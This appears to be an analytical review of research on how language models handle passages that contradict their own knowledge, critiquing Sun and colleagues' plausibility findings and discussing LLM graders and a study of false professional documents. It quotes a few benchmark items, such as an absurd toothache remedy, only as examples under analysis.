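Sun and colleagues started with about 13,700 candidate items for each of the five open models, and their check for consistent beliefs removed between 54% and 99% of them. Many of the remaining items presumably pair the same question with different passages, because both source collections contain only a few hundred questions.

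Every item then had three main passages:

- **No contradiction:** the real passage that supports the model's own answer.
- **Plausible contradiction:** the real passage that supports the other answer.
- **Implausible contradiction:** a passage that GPT-4o rewrote to support a new and unlikely answer.

GPT-4o was instructed to remove any explanation and make the passage as implausible as possible, but still to "trick an average human" and avoid anything that read like science fiction or fantasy. The passage about the witch's dance party on Phobos breaks that last rule. The prompt included an example about the year the US Navy adopted the Whitehead torpedo. The real passages give 1892 and 1894. The implausible one gives 1752, 24 years before the United States declared independence, and has the French Navy selling the design.

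Next, a language model rated how likely each rewritten passage was, from 1 to 5. The prompt included the two real passages and stated that both deserved a 5. This checks that the implausible passages are implausible, but it assumes the real ones are plausible.

Finally, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 each had to answer the question from the passage. If either gave an unexpected answer, Sun and colleagues dropped the question. This removed between 4 and 38 questions for each open model. Human reviewers checked 30 items each for the OLMo, Mistral and Qwen models and found no errors.

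### One village, five tasks

Sun and colleagues illustrate the tasks with Kodimunai, a fishing village in southern India. The question is what most of its residents do for a living, and the model's own answer is fishing. The plausible contradiction is a passage about residents who work in IT, medicine, engineering and trading. With that passage, the five tasks look like this:

| Task | What the prompt asks for | Expected reply |
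|---|---|---|
| Copying | The sentence in the passage that answers the question, word for word | The sentence about IT and medicine |
| Passage only | An answer based strictly on the passage | IT, medicine, engineering, trading |
| Memory only | An answer from the model's own belief, ignoring the passage | Fishing |
| Combining | An answer that uses both the model's knowledge and the passage, which may be unreliable | Both |
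| Two passages | An answer that reflects this passage and another one about fishing | Both |

In every task except copying, the model wrote an explanation and then chose from four options. For Kodimunai, the options were aerospace engineering, fishing, the IT group and farming. Aerospace engineering is evidently the implausible answer, though much less absurd than a dance party on a moon. Farming is a wrong answer that no passage supports.

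The example also shows that some of the real passages contradict each other only loosely. The passage about IT says that "many" residents work in such fields, but not that these are the most common occupations. A longer version adds that fishing is the only noticeable local industry, so a model that still answered "fishing" after reading it may have interpreted the passage correctly.

The first four tasks use one passage at a time, so any disagreement is between the passage and the model's memory. In the last task, both conflicting claims appear in the text the model is given. This task is the main basis for Sun and colleagues' doubts about the plausibility heuristic.

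### When the model should ignore the passage

The memory-only task gives the clearest evidence, because a model following the instructions would not let the passage influence its answer. The table shows how often each model gave only its own answer.

| Model | Items | No contradiction | Implausible contradiction | Plausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7,250 | 89.2% | 71.8% | 33.7% |
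| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,217 | 82.8% | 62.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,250 | 76.7% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 2,893 | 62.6% | 51.4% | 18.4% |
| OLMo2-13B | 456 | 57.5% | 50.4% | 31.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 177 | 55.7% | 31.2% | 11.9% |

All six models gave up their own answers more often after a plausible contradiction than after an implausible one. The difference ranged from 14 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B to 38 for GPT-5.2. If the models had merely failed to understand that they should ignore the passage, both kinds of contradiction should have changed their answers at similar rates.

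A model that chose both fishing and IT would also fail here, since exact-match scoring accepts only the expected answer. This was rare. Partial credit raises the open models' scores on plausible contradictions by at most about 6 points, so when they failed, they had usually dropped their own answer altogether. The scores don't show how often they chose the passage's answer instead of an unrelated one like farming.

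The pattern matches what Wu and colleagues found with altered drug doses, where GPT-4o accepted a believable error and rejected an extreme one. Sun and colleagues found it in a much stronger model, on a task where the prompt forbids using the passage. GPT-5.2 was the best of the six models at stating its own beliefs when the passage agreed with them, but it kept to those beliefs only a third of the time when a plausible passage contradicted them.

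The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. People wrote the plausible passages and GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones, so plausibility may not account for the whole difference. One appendix table restricted to items that three of the models had fully mastered shows the opposite order, but its figures are older than the current main results.

### When the model should follow the passage

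In the passage-only task, the right answer is whatever the passage supports, so a high score means that the model followed it.

| Model | No contradiction | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4% | 70.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8% | 47.2% | 42.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 38.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 48.9% | 55.1% |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9% | 16.0% | 4.8% |

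Every model did worse when the passage contradicted its memory, so memory interferes even when the prompt rules out using it. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradictions than on passages that agreed with its memory, compared with 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 36 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The effect of plausibility differed between models, however. Qwen2.5-14B followed plausible passages far more often than implausible ones, and Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-13B tended to do the same. Mistral-7B followed implausible passages more often, by about 10 points. OLMo2-7B did too, by 6 points, but with only 177 items, that difference could easily be chance.

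OLMo2-13B's scores are also odd when the passage agreed with what the model already knew. The expected answer was then the same in both tasks, but the model gave it 57.5% of the time when it had to ignore the passage and only 25.9% of the time when it had to use it. This gap probably has more to do with how the model handled the prompt than with any conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge.

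Refusing to repeat an implausible claim is a failure in this task, but often an understandable one. A model that reads that the US Navy adopted a torpedo in 1752 and answers "1892" has ignored its instructions, but it has also protected the user from an absurd error. The best reply would state what the passage says and add that it must be wrong. The final answer had to be a single letter, which left little room for that, but the models wrote an explanation first, and some may have objected there.

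### Copying and combining

The copying task is the control, since it needs almost no knowledge. All five open models copied implausible passages more accurately (F1 scores of 73% to 85%) than plausible ones (66% to 80%). Exact match was below 2% in every case, presumably because trivial differences in the copied text counted as errors. The models copied plausible passages that contradicted their knowledge as accurately, or nearly as accurately, as passages that agreed with it.

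The implausible passages seem to have been easier to use. Sun and colleagues suggest that they may be less ambiguous because they stand out so clearly from real facts. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o had removed the original explanations, which would make the answer easier to find. This difference could explain why Mistral-7B followed implausible passages more often in the passage-only task. It also makes Qwen2.5-14B's result stronger evidence that plausibility matters, because that model favoured plausible passages even though they were slightly harder to copy from.

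In the combining task, models must give two answers, one from memory and one from the passage. When the passage contained a plausible contradiction, three of the five open models never gave exactly the two expected answers, and the best, Qwen2.5-14B, did so 2.1% of the time. The rates rose only to between 5.7% and 14.3% when the contradiction was implausible.

The F1 scores look much better, but mostly because they reward half an answer. A reply that names one of the two expected answers and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5:

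F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

A model that always gave just one of the two answers would therefore score 67%. The open models scored between 32% and 63% with plausible contradictions and between 43% and 69% with implausible ones. Three scored higher with implausible passages, OLMo2-13B scored clearly lower, and Qwen2.5-14B scored slightly lower.

It is hard to infer from these numbers how much the models trusted the text. The prompt warned that the source was "not always reliable", so a model that left out aerospace engineering may have used good judgement, although Sun and colleagues count the omission as an error. Leaving out the IT answer is harder to defend, because that answer has real support.

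### Explaining the contradiction, or just repeating it

An explanation can make an unfamiliar claim easier to accept. To measure this, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o expand each plausible contradiction into a passage explaining why its answer is right. The sentence about IT and medicine in Kodimunai became five about rising education, better access to professional training and the village's closeness to cities.

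The explanations made models follow the passage more, whether or not they should have. The table gives exact-match scores for the plausible contradiction, before and after the explanation was added.

| Model | Passage only (should follow it) | Memory only (should ignore it) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2% → 85.5% | 25.7% → 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% → 57.4% | 48.5% → 28.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% → 42.2% | 18.4% → 6.4% |
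| OLMo2-7B | 48.9% → 47.2% | 11.9% → 7.4% |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0% → 20.2% | 31.6% → 18.0% |

When the contradiction came with an explanation, Qwen2.5-14B almost never gave only its own answer, even though the prompt told it to. The claim hadn't changed, so this resembles Xie and colleagues' finding that models adopt false answers from passages written to support them. But the rewritten passages also state their answer more directly. In the Kodimunai example, the explained version calls the new occupations "prevalent", which answers the question much better than "many of the residents" did.

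Explained passages are also longer, so Sun and colleagues made a third version by repeating the original passage until it was about as long as the explained one. Repetition worked at least as well as an explanation in the passage-only task and did less harm in the memory-only task.

Repetition also changed the kind of mistake the models made when they should have given two answers. The next table shows what the wrong replies contained, averaged across models.

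| Version of the plausible passage | Combining task: only the passage's answer | Two-passage task: only the contradicting passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.0% | 23.1% |
| With an explanation | 35.5% | 23.2% |
| Repeated | 45.7% | 48.1% |

Schuster and colleagues likewise found that a copied table could outweigh a better source. Sun and colleagues attribute the effect partly to *majority bias*, a tendency to give whichever answer appears most often in the text. If that is right, developers who repeat a document in the prompt to make a model pay attention to it will also make the model less likely to mention opposing views.

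It is less clear why explanations did more harm than repetition in the memory-only task. One untested possibility is that a model answering only from memory can discount a sentence repeated five times, but treats an explanation as new information.

### Does firmer wording help?

Sun and colleagues tested whether firmer instructions change how Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B use the passage. They tried three strengths of wording, from "Try to answer based on..." to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use...".

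In the memory-only task, the firmest wording raised Mistral-7B's score on plausible contradictions from 18.5% to 23.1%. Its score on implausible ones rose more, from 36.5% to 47.0%, so the gap grew. Firm wording lowered OLMo2-7B's average across all tasks from 45.2% to 30.8%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the wording changes the scores but not the pattern, which holds for Mistral-7B in the memory-only task but not in the passage-only task. There, the model did better with contradictions than without them at every strength of wording. With the neutral wording, it scored 44.8% when the passage agreed with it, 57.5% with a plausible contradiction and 57.9% with an implausible one, compared with 65.3%, 28.5% and 38.2% in the main results. This reversal suggests that the passage-only results depend heavily on the exact prompt and that the memory-only results are safer to rely on.

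### When the model marks someone else's answer

Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because they had doubts about using a model to grade free-text answers. Such a grader must decide whether a reply matches a reference answer, so its task resembles the passage-only task. If the reference is wrong and the grader has learned the correct answer, it may mark a matching reply as wrong.

To check, they had GPT-4o and two people grade 50 free-text replies. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

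kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two people agreed with each other at 0.90, and GPT-4o agreed with them at 0.79 on average. For 50 replies, that gap is small, about three verdicts if chance alone would produce 40% agreement.

In the paper's printed example, the question is whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer is yes. The implausible passage recommends sandpaper and motor oil, and the reply repeats this advice. GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous, even though it had been told not to check facts. The model's prior knowledge may explain this, but so may safety training, which would make many models reluctant to approve such advice.

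Graders also make mistakes unrelated to what they know. When Hou and colleagues used Llama-3-70B as a grader, it marked 39.6% of Mistral-7B's replies as correct, while people accepted only 20.8%. Mistral-7B often gave both contradictory answers and tried to reconcile them, and the grader wrongly accepted this as a proper account of the disagreement.

A much larger test supports the basic concern. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade replies against them. Half the replies matched the new reference and half matched the original, so the grader only had to compare each reply with the new reference. Some replacements were plausible, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann in place of Gianluigi Buffon. Others were random answers of the same type, such as Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The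 table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the graders lost on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Grader | Plausible wrong reference | Random wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 3.5 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The losses came mainly from graders rejecting replies that matched the reference. When Lee and colleagues instead replaced the reference with the grader's own answer, the losses almost vanished, so they were caused by the conflict between the reference and the grader's memory.

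This is cleaner evidence about plausibility than the passage-only task provides, because a reference is only a short answer, with no style, supporting argument or surrounding text to contradict it. All seven graders whose full results Lee and colleagues list lost more accuracy with random references than with plausible ones, on all four sets of questions. Models that must defer to a supplied answer evidently do so more readily when it is believable. Qwen2.5-14B behaved the same way with passages, while Mistral-7B did the opposite.

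Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step widened the gap between plausible and random references. On SciQ, its loss on plausible references fell from 22.0 points to 17.8, but its loss on random ones rose from 48.7 to 66.2. A loss that large means it was right at most 34% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Reasoning apparently gave it more opportunity to notice that the reference was wrong, which it was supposed to ignore.

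Sun and colleagues warn that stronger models may make worse graders, citing GPT-5.2's steep fall in the memory-only task. But that fall doesn't support the warning, because GPT-5.2 followed the supplied text too much, while a biased grader follows it too little. GPT-5 lost at most 3 points on any set of questions, which also counts against the warning, at least when the reference is a short factual answer.

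## Does that study show that the habit breaks down?

In the two-passage task, where the conflict is explicit in the text, Sun and colleagues found that all six models scored higher when the contradicting passage was implausible. This result, which they call counterintuitive, is their main reason for writing that the habit of trusting plausible text "does not strictly hold" under explicit conflict.

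Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Language models ordinarily put more trust in text that seems plausible or credible.
2. When two passages contradict each other on the page, models score higher if the contradicting passage is implausible.
3. A higher score means that the model relied more on the contradicting passage.
4. Therefore, models do not consistently trust the more plausible text once the conflict is explicit.

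The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The premise about ordinary trust is reasonable to accept, given how models respond to government sources and fake references, although that evidence is more about credibility than plausibility. The premise about scores is true of the main results but less robust than it looks. The main problem is treating the score as a measure of reliance.

### Six models, one direction

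| Model | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.2% | 54.4% | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.7% | 66.6% | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 67.1% | 6.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | 60.9% | 65.8% | 4.9 |
| OLMo2-7B | 43.3% | 46.3% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1% | 61.0% | 1.9 |

These are F1 scores. OLMo2-7B had so few questions that its three-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the difference goes in the same direction for every model.

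That direction depends partly on the prompt. When Sun and colleagues varied the firmness of their instructions to Mistral-7B, the model with the largest gap, the gap shrank and then reversed:

| Instructions to Mistral-7B | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Main results | 41.2% | 54.4% |
| Weak wording | 46.0% | 50.9% |
| Neutral wording | 49.4% | 50.8% |
| Strong wording | 57.2% | 55.5% |

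The published breakdown covers only Mistral-7B, so the other five gaps may be less sensitive to wording. Still, a result that can disappear when the wording changes is weak evidence for a general claim about what models trust.

### A score that cannot tell the passages apart

The task expects both the model's own answer and the one from the contradicting passage. For the village of Kodimunai, these are fishing and the group of jobs that includes IT, respectively. As in the combining task, a reply that names only one answer has an F1 of 2/3, or 67%, whichever one it names.

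A model that ignored both passages and always gave its own answer would therefore score 66.7%, which is higher than eleven of the twelve scores in the first table. A model that always repeated the contradicting passage instead would get the same score. So would a model that listed all four options on every question, because its precision would be 1/2 and its recall 1.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, first after reading passages that plausibly contradict what it knows, then after reading implausible contradictions. The last two columns show two ways it might respond to the implausible passages.

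| Replies out of 100 | Plausible contradiction | Implausible, model mostly distrusts it | Implausible, model mostly trusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer only | 50 | 80 | 5 |
| Contradicting answer only | 50 | 5 | 80 |
| Both answers | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| **F1** | **66.7%** | **71.7%** | **71.7%** |
| **Exact match** | **0%** | **15%** | **15%** |

The score rises by five points in both cases, but the share of replies that mention the contradicting answer at all falls from 50% to 20% in one case and rises to 95% in the other. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model trusts absurd text or mostly ignores it.

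Even a reply that includes the absurd answer doesn't necessarily show that the model trusts it. In the prompt, the user asks for "the comprehensive view of all given contexts", even if that view contains contradictions. A model that replies with both fishing and aerospace engineering has followed that instruction, and it may still think the second passage is nonsense. Because the task rewards reporting, a model could get full marks by faithfully reporting an absurd claim without believing it.

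### More replies that give both sides

Exact match, which counts only complete replies, gives a better idea of what changed. Sun and colleagues report it for the five open models but not for GPT-5.2.

| Model | Both answers, plausible contradiction | Both answers, implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 14.3% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.4% | 12.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.1% | 3.4% |
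| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.2% | 9.7% |

Four of the five models gave both answers more often when one of them was absurd. The fifth, Qwen2.5-14B, already gave both answers about one time in ten, and its rate hardly changed.

These fuller replies could explain much of the rise in F1. A reply that names both answers scores 1, while a reply that names only one scores 2/3. Qwen2.5-7B gave both answers 13 percentage points more often. If all of those replies would otherwise have named just one answer, the change would add about 4.3 points to its F1, out of an actual rise of 6.9. For OLMo2-13B, the same calculation gives 4.1 points out of 4.9.

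Mistral-7B's gain needs another explanation as well. Its F1 rose by 13.2 points, but its exact match rose by only 7.7. Even if every new full reply replaced one that had scored zero, the other 5.5 points would have to come from replies that earned more partial credit. Those replies might have named the model's own answer, the absurd one, or one of these together with a wrong option, but we can't tell which from the score.

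Perhaps models give both sides more often when one side is absurd because a stark contradiction is easier to notice. Hou and colleagues got a similar improvement by telling models to look out for contradictions. If the main difficulty is noticing the conflict, an absurd passage could help in some of the same ways as that instruction. The finding would then be about conflict detection rather than trust. That would be fairly encouraging, except that users most need to hear about plausible disagreements, which would be harder for models to notice.

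### The missing half of the error chart

Sun and colleagues' chart of wrong replies, which they used to show the effect of repetition, does separate the model's own answer from the contradicting one. For plausible contradictions, 37.4% of the wrong replies gave only the model's own answer, 23.1% gave only the contradicting answer, and 39.4% gave neither. So among wrong replies that gave just one of the two answers, the model's own answer outnumbered the contradicting one by roughly three to two.

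But the chart covers only plausible contradictions. It has no bar for implausible ones, which is the bar the argument needs.

With that bar, a reader could compare the 23.1% with the equivalent figure for absurd passages. If models gave only the absurd answer in, say, 5% of their replies, plausibility would still matter a great deal when the conflict is on the page. A figure of 40% would be strong evidence for the authors' reading. The comparison should use shares of all replies, because the number of wrong replies also changes, and should include replies that gave both answers. Sun and colleagues produced the same breakdown for the other conditions, so producing the missing figures should take little extra work.

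Other experimenters have used designs in which the answer reveals what the model followed. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tests whether models follow a document or a line of reasoning supplied with it. The experimenters took questions that require two steps and made a second version of the evidence for each, replacing the right answer with a false one of the same type. They kept only the pairs for which a separate model recovered the intended answer from each version, which left 683 pairs from one collection of questions and 417 from another. Each tested model then wrote out its reasoning from both versions. The experimenters paired each version of the evidence with each line of reasoning, so that the two agreed in two of the four combinations and conflicted in the other two. When they conflict, the evidence and the reasoning support different answers, so the model's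 answer shows which one it followed.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) describes a test in which two sources give different answers to the same question. Each pair of prompts swaps the answers between the sources and keeps everything else the same, including the order of the passages. A model that follows a particular source should change its answer after the swap, while a model that prefers a particular answer should give it both times.

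The swap would also work well for testing plausibility, which neither experiment studied. An experimenter could write two short passages about Phobos, one crediting boulders and the other crediting either Mars's gravity or Mars's shadow, and ask a model for the single best answer. Swapping the claims between the passages would show whether the model was responding to the claim or to the passage around it.

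### Three versions and three readings

The study's account of this result has changed twice. In the June 2025 version, accuracy was at least 10% higher when the contradicting passage was *plausible*, the reverse of the current result, and the conclusion was that models favour whichever passage seems more plausible. In the September 2025 version, accuracy was higher with implausible passages, as it is now, but the conclusion was still that models prefer plausible ones. The 2026 version reports the same order under the heading "More plausible ≠ higher reliance".

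So the same order of scores supported one conclusion in September and the opposite conclusion the following year, because the scores are consistent with both. A reader in September could suppose that models scored worse with plausible contradictions because they followed the contradicting passage instead of their own answer. A reader in 2026 could suppose that models scored better with implausible ones because they used those passages more.

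The change between June and September was a change in the numbers themselves, and simple arithmetic seems to explain it. The June figures match running averages of the later ones, taken across the columns of the results table. The columns run in this order: no contradiction, plausible contradiction, plausible contradiction with an explanation, implausible contradiction. For Mistral-7B in the memory-only task, the calculation goes like this:

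| Passage | Later figure | Running average of the later figures | June figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contradiction | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Plausible | 18.4 | (62.6 + 18.4) ÷ 2 = 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Plausible, with explanation | 6.4 | (62.6 + 18.4 + 6.4) ÷ 3 = 29.1 | 29.2 |
| Implausible | 51.4 | (62.6 + 18.4 + 6.4 + 51.4) ÷ 4 = 34.7 | 34.7 |

The one mismatch, 29.1 against 29.2, is within rounding error. Any four numbers are the running averages of some other four, so the pattern is meaningful only because the later table contains exactly those four.

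A program that never reset its count between kinds of passage would produce this pattern, because each kind has the same number of questions. That explanation is only a guess, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it, and anyone with the two tables can repeat the calculation.

The averaging makes plausible passages look good because their column comes second, so the high score from passages that agree with the model counts for half of its figure. The implausible column comes last, where that score counts for only a quarter. In the row above, the averaging turns a lead of 33 points for implausible passages into a lead of almost 6 points for plausible ones.

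The same running average can also explain the June result on two passages. Applied to the later exact-match scores, it gives plausible contradictions a lead of 10 to 18 points in all five open models, very close to the "at least 10%" in the June version. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's later scores are 79.5, 1.3, 1.5 and 14.3, and their running average is 40.4 at the plausible column and 24.2 at the implausible one. If the June figures were running averages, the apparent preference came from the averaging, not the models.

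### The table that still has the June figures

One table in the 2026 version appears to still use the old calculation. To test whether their results held when a model was very sure of its answer, Sun and colleagues selected the questions that the model always answered as expected when the passage agreed with it. In the table as printed, plausible contradictions score higher than implausible ones in every row, which contradicts the findings that Sun and colleagues say it confirms.

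The row for OLMo2-7B in the two-passage task reads 100, 50, 33.3, 25. To undo a running average, multiply each figure by its position in the row and subtract the same product for the figure before it:

- No contradiction: 1 × 100 = 100
- Plausible: 2 × 50 − 1 × 100 = 0
- Plausible, with explanation: 3 × 33.3 − 2 × 50 = 0, within rounding
- Implausible: 4 × 25 − 3 × 33.3 = 0, within rounding

The original scores were presumably 100, 0, 0 and 0. OLMo2-7B never gave exactly the two expected answers, whatever the contradicting passage said. A running average of one perfect score followed by three zeros gives a whole, a half, a third and a quarter, and it would be a strange coincidence if the real scores followed the same sequence.

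The same steps reverse the order in the other models' rows:

| Model and task | As printed (plausible, implausible) | After undoing the average (plausible, implausible) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, two passages | 50.8, 28.5 | 1.6, 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two passages | 51.6, 29.9 | 3.2, 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B, memory only | 63.5, 45.3 | 27.0, 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, memory only | 75.6, 59.2 | 51.2, 59.8 |

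The recovered figures are uncertain by a few tenths of a point because of rounding, but they agree well with the main results. The study's claim that confidence makes little difference to the overall pattern is therefore probably right, even though its printed table seems to show the opposite. The OLMo2-7B data is weak evidence either way, because the model's recovered scores in the passage-only task (75%, 62.5% and 75%) could come from as few as eight questions.

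### More than plausibility separates the passages

Even if the missing bar were available and showed that models lean towards the implausible passage, it wouldn't be clear that implausibility was the reason, because the two kinds of passage differ in several other ways.

How the contradictions were written matters especially when a model sees two passages together. GPT-4o made the implausible ones by rewriting real passages, and the paper describes each original as the passage that supports the model's own answer. In the two-passage task, a model would then see a passage next to an altered copy of it. In the torpedo example from GPT-4o's instructions, both the original and the rewrite open with the US Navy starting to use the Whitehead torpedo, then give a year, then say where the design or the right to make it came from. A reader comparing them would notice the different years almost at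 once. A plausible contradiction is written separately, often with its own emphasis, so its disagreement with the other passage can be much harder to identify.

Another difficulty is that the questions are contested, and each model had already rejected the plausible rival answer during the check on its beliefs. The models weren't asked about the implausible answers, which didn't exist yet. A model that leaves the plausible rival out of its reply may therefore be repeating its earlier judgement of that particular answer. The plausible rivals also come from Wikipedia and the web, so the models have probably seen many of them in training, whereas GPT-4o invented the implausible answers.

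Wan and colleagues' collection consists entirely of yes-or-no questions, and it isn't clear that such questions can have an implausible *answer*. If a model's own answer is no, every passage that contradicts it has to support yes. In the toothache example, the passage about motor oil supports the answer that people can treat a toothache at home, which is ordinary advice for mild pain. A model could give that answer because the answer itself is plausible, without giving any weight to the claim about motor oil.

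Sun and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4o to rewrite passages may have introduced quirks that real documents don't have. They add that a model may do better on text edited by a similar model, which is a particular concern for GPT-5.2 because OpenAI made both it and GPT-4o.

For the two-passage task, the removal of explanations from the implausible passages seems the least worrying confound, because adding explanations to the *plausible* passages barely changed the scores. Mistral-7B's F1 fell from 41.2% to 38.1%, and no other open model's score moved by as much as a point. Removing an explanation isn't quite the reverse of adding one, but it is unlikely to account for a 13-point gap.

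Most of these differences would make the implausible answer easier to find or the contradiction easier to see. They would shift the scores in the direction Sun and colleagues observed, even with no change in what the models trust.

### The best case for the authors' reading

The claim that a heuristic "does not strictly hold" means only that it has exceptions, so a few clear ones would be enough to support it.

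The passage-only task may include some cases where the habit breaks down. The model has to give a single answer in that task, so the score does show whether it followed the passage. Qwen2.5-14B followed plausible passages much more often than implausible ones, but Mistral-7B followed implausible ones more often, by about 10 points. Mistral-7B's result counts against the idea that plausibility governs trust in every model.

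The table of confident answers strengthens this point, but its averages obscure the difference between plausible and implausible passages. On questions it had fully mastered, Mistral-7B followed implausible passages 34.0% of the time and plausible ones 25.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, which favoured plausible passages in the main results, followed implausible ones more often here, by 47.5% to 42.8%. OLMo2-7B followed each kind 75% of the time. None of the three favoured plausible passages, which is better evidence for the paper's claim than anything in the two-passage scores.

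They could also point to the exact-match results. A model that dismissed absurd text would presumably leave the absurd answer out of its reply, so it would give both answers less often when one was absurd. Four of the five open models gave both answers more often in that case, so these models don't simply discard implausible passages when a better one is available.

These points are fair, but they don't establish the stated conclusion. The passage-only task supplies one passage at a time, so the conflict is between the passage and the model's memory, not between two passages. Its instructions also forbid the model to use its own knowledge, so following an absurd passage reflects obedience as much as trust. Mistral-7B's preference doesn't hold when the instructions are reworded. With weak instructions it followed plausible passages more often (57.8% to 53.2%), and with neutral or strong ones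 there was almost no difference. In the exact-match results, models report an absurd claim when the prompt asks for every view, which they could do even if they judged the claim false.

The memory-only task is strong evidence that the habit holds. A model that gives the passage's answer in this task can't be following instructions, and all six models abandoned their own answer more often for a plausible contradiction than for an implausible one. Sun and colleagues themselves describe this as an effect of plausibility.

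### Whether the habit breaks down

The study doesn't show that the habit breaks down. The two-passage scores show that models usually give more complete replies when one of two conflicting passages is absurd, at least with the main prompt, but not which passage the models trusted. The phrase "does not strictly hold" is defensible as a remark about all five tasks together, since plausibility didn't always make a model follow a passage. As a finding about explicit conflict, it rests on a score that credits a model equally whether it keeps its own answer or abandons it.

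The results also don't show that models still favor plausible text once the conflict is visible. The June figures that seemed to show this were probably a product of the averaging, and the September reading has the same problem with F1 as the 2026 one.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of making a conflict explicit. Going from one passage to two makes the contradiction visible, but it also adds written support for the model's own answer and changes the expected reply from one answer to two. An experimenter could separate these effects by always asking for a single best answer and comparing three prompts for each contradiction: the contradicting passage alone, the same passage with a note that other sources disagree, and the same passage beside one that supports the model's answer. If adding the note was enough to eliminate the gap between plausible and implausible contradictions,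 the explicit conflict would be the cause. If the gap disappeared only with the supporting passage, the cause would more likely be the written evidence for the model's answer.

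## False professional documents: what models follow, notice and tell the user

It matters to users whether a model tells them that a document looks wrong, but a score for the final answer doesn't measure this. Luo and colleagues' false emergency-medicine document, for example, recommends the wrong procedure for a stab wound to the chest. Suppose a doctor uploads it and asks a model to turn it into a hospital protocol. The model *follows* the document if it puts the wrong procedure in the protocol. It *notices* the conflict if it recognises that the document contradicts what it knows. It *tells* the doctor if it mentions the conflict in its reply, which it may not do even if it noticed.

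| What the model does about the conflict | Protocol has the wrong procedure | Protocol has the right procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Notices and tells | The doctor can still catch the error | The doctor learns that the document is wrong |
| Notices but doesn't tell | The doctor gets no warning | The protocol is safe, but the doctor still trusts the document |
| Doesn't notice | The doctor gets no warning, and the model's reasoning shows no sign of trouble | The protocol is right, but only by luck |

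An accuracy score counts every answer in the middle column as wrong and every answer in the last column as right. Two models could each follow 60 of 100 false documents and get the same score, even if one warned the user about 50 of those 60 and the other warned about none.

Luo and colleagues measured all three behaviours in five recent models: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, and two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models were much less likely to mention a false claim when it was plausible.

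### From an exam question to a hospital protocol

The researchers based the false documents on the 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, they gave a language model one answer, without saying whether the answer was right, and told it to write a confident supporting passage with data and citations. They also ran the same prompts with the correct answer, so every false document has a true counterpart.

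Another model then rewrote each passage at three levels of formality. The casual version is a three-sentence LinkedIn post with an invented author and a reaction count. The medium version reads like an encyclopedia article with numbered references, and the formal version is an analytical paper for professionals.

The researchers also varied the stakes. In the low-stakes version of the chest-wound task, the user wants help with personal study notes. In the high-stakes version, the user is updating an emergency department's protocol. Both versions use the same document. By the study's definition, the second is riskier because a particular group of people will rely on the text as vetted and will receive it through an official channel.

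Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies and, where available, the reasoning traces separately. It counted a conflict as detected only if the tested model objected to the document's central claim, so a complaint about a doubtful reference wasn't enough.

### Choosing an answer after reading the document

Before the realistic tasks, Luo and colleagues ran a multiple-choice test like those in earlier studies. Each model read a false passage and a question, wrote two to four sentences of justification, and picked an option. The passages came from the researchers' own medium-register documents, Xie and colleagues' collection, and FaithEval (Ming and colleagues, 2025). The researchers again kept only questions that all five models could answer unaided.

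The models picked the false answer more than half the time on every set of questions except FaithEval. They picked it more often with the new documents than with either older collection, and most often in psychology. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the two open models.

FaithEval's passages are much cruder. The ones Luo and colleagues used contradict common sense or basic science, and models mostly did not follow them.

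FaithEval counts that refusal as a mistake. *aiXamine* (2025), which includes the test in a larger set of safety checks, explains that the test rewards a model for sticking to the supplied text even when the text is wrong. The model is expected to report a conflict between two supplied documents, but to repeat a single document that contradicts what it knows. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that models often fail to repeat such a document because they revert to common sense. So the two groups of researchers agree on how models respond to absurd passages, but one counts that response as correct and the other counts it as a mistake.

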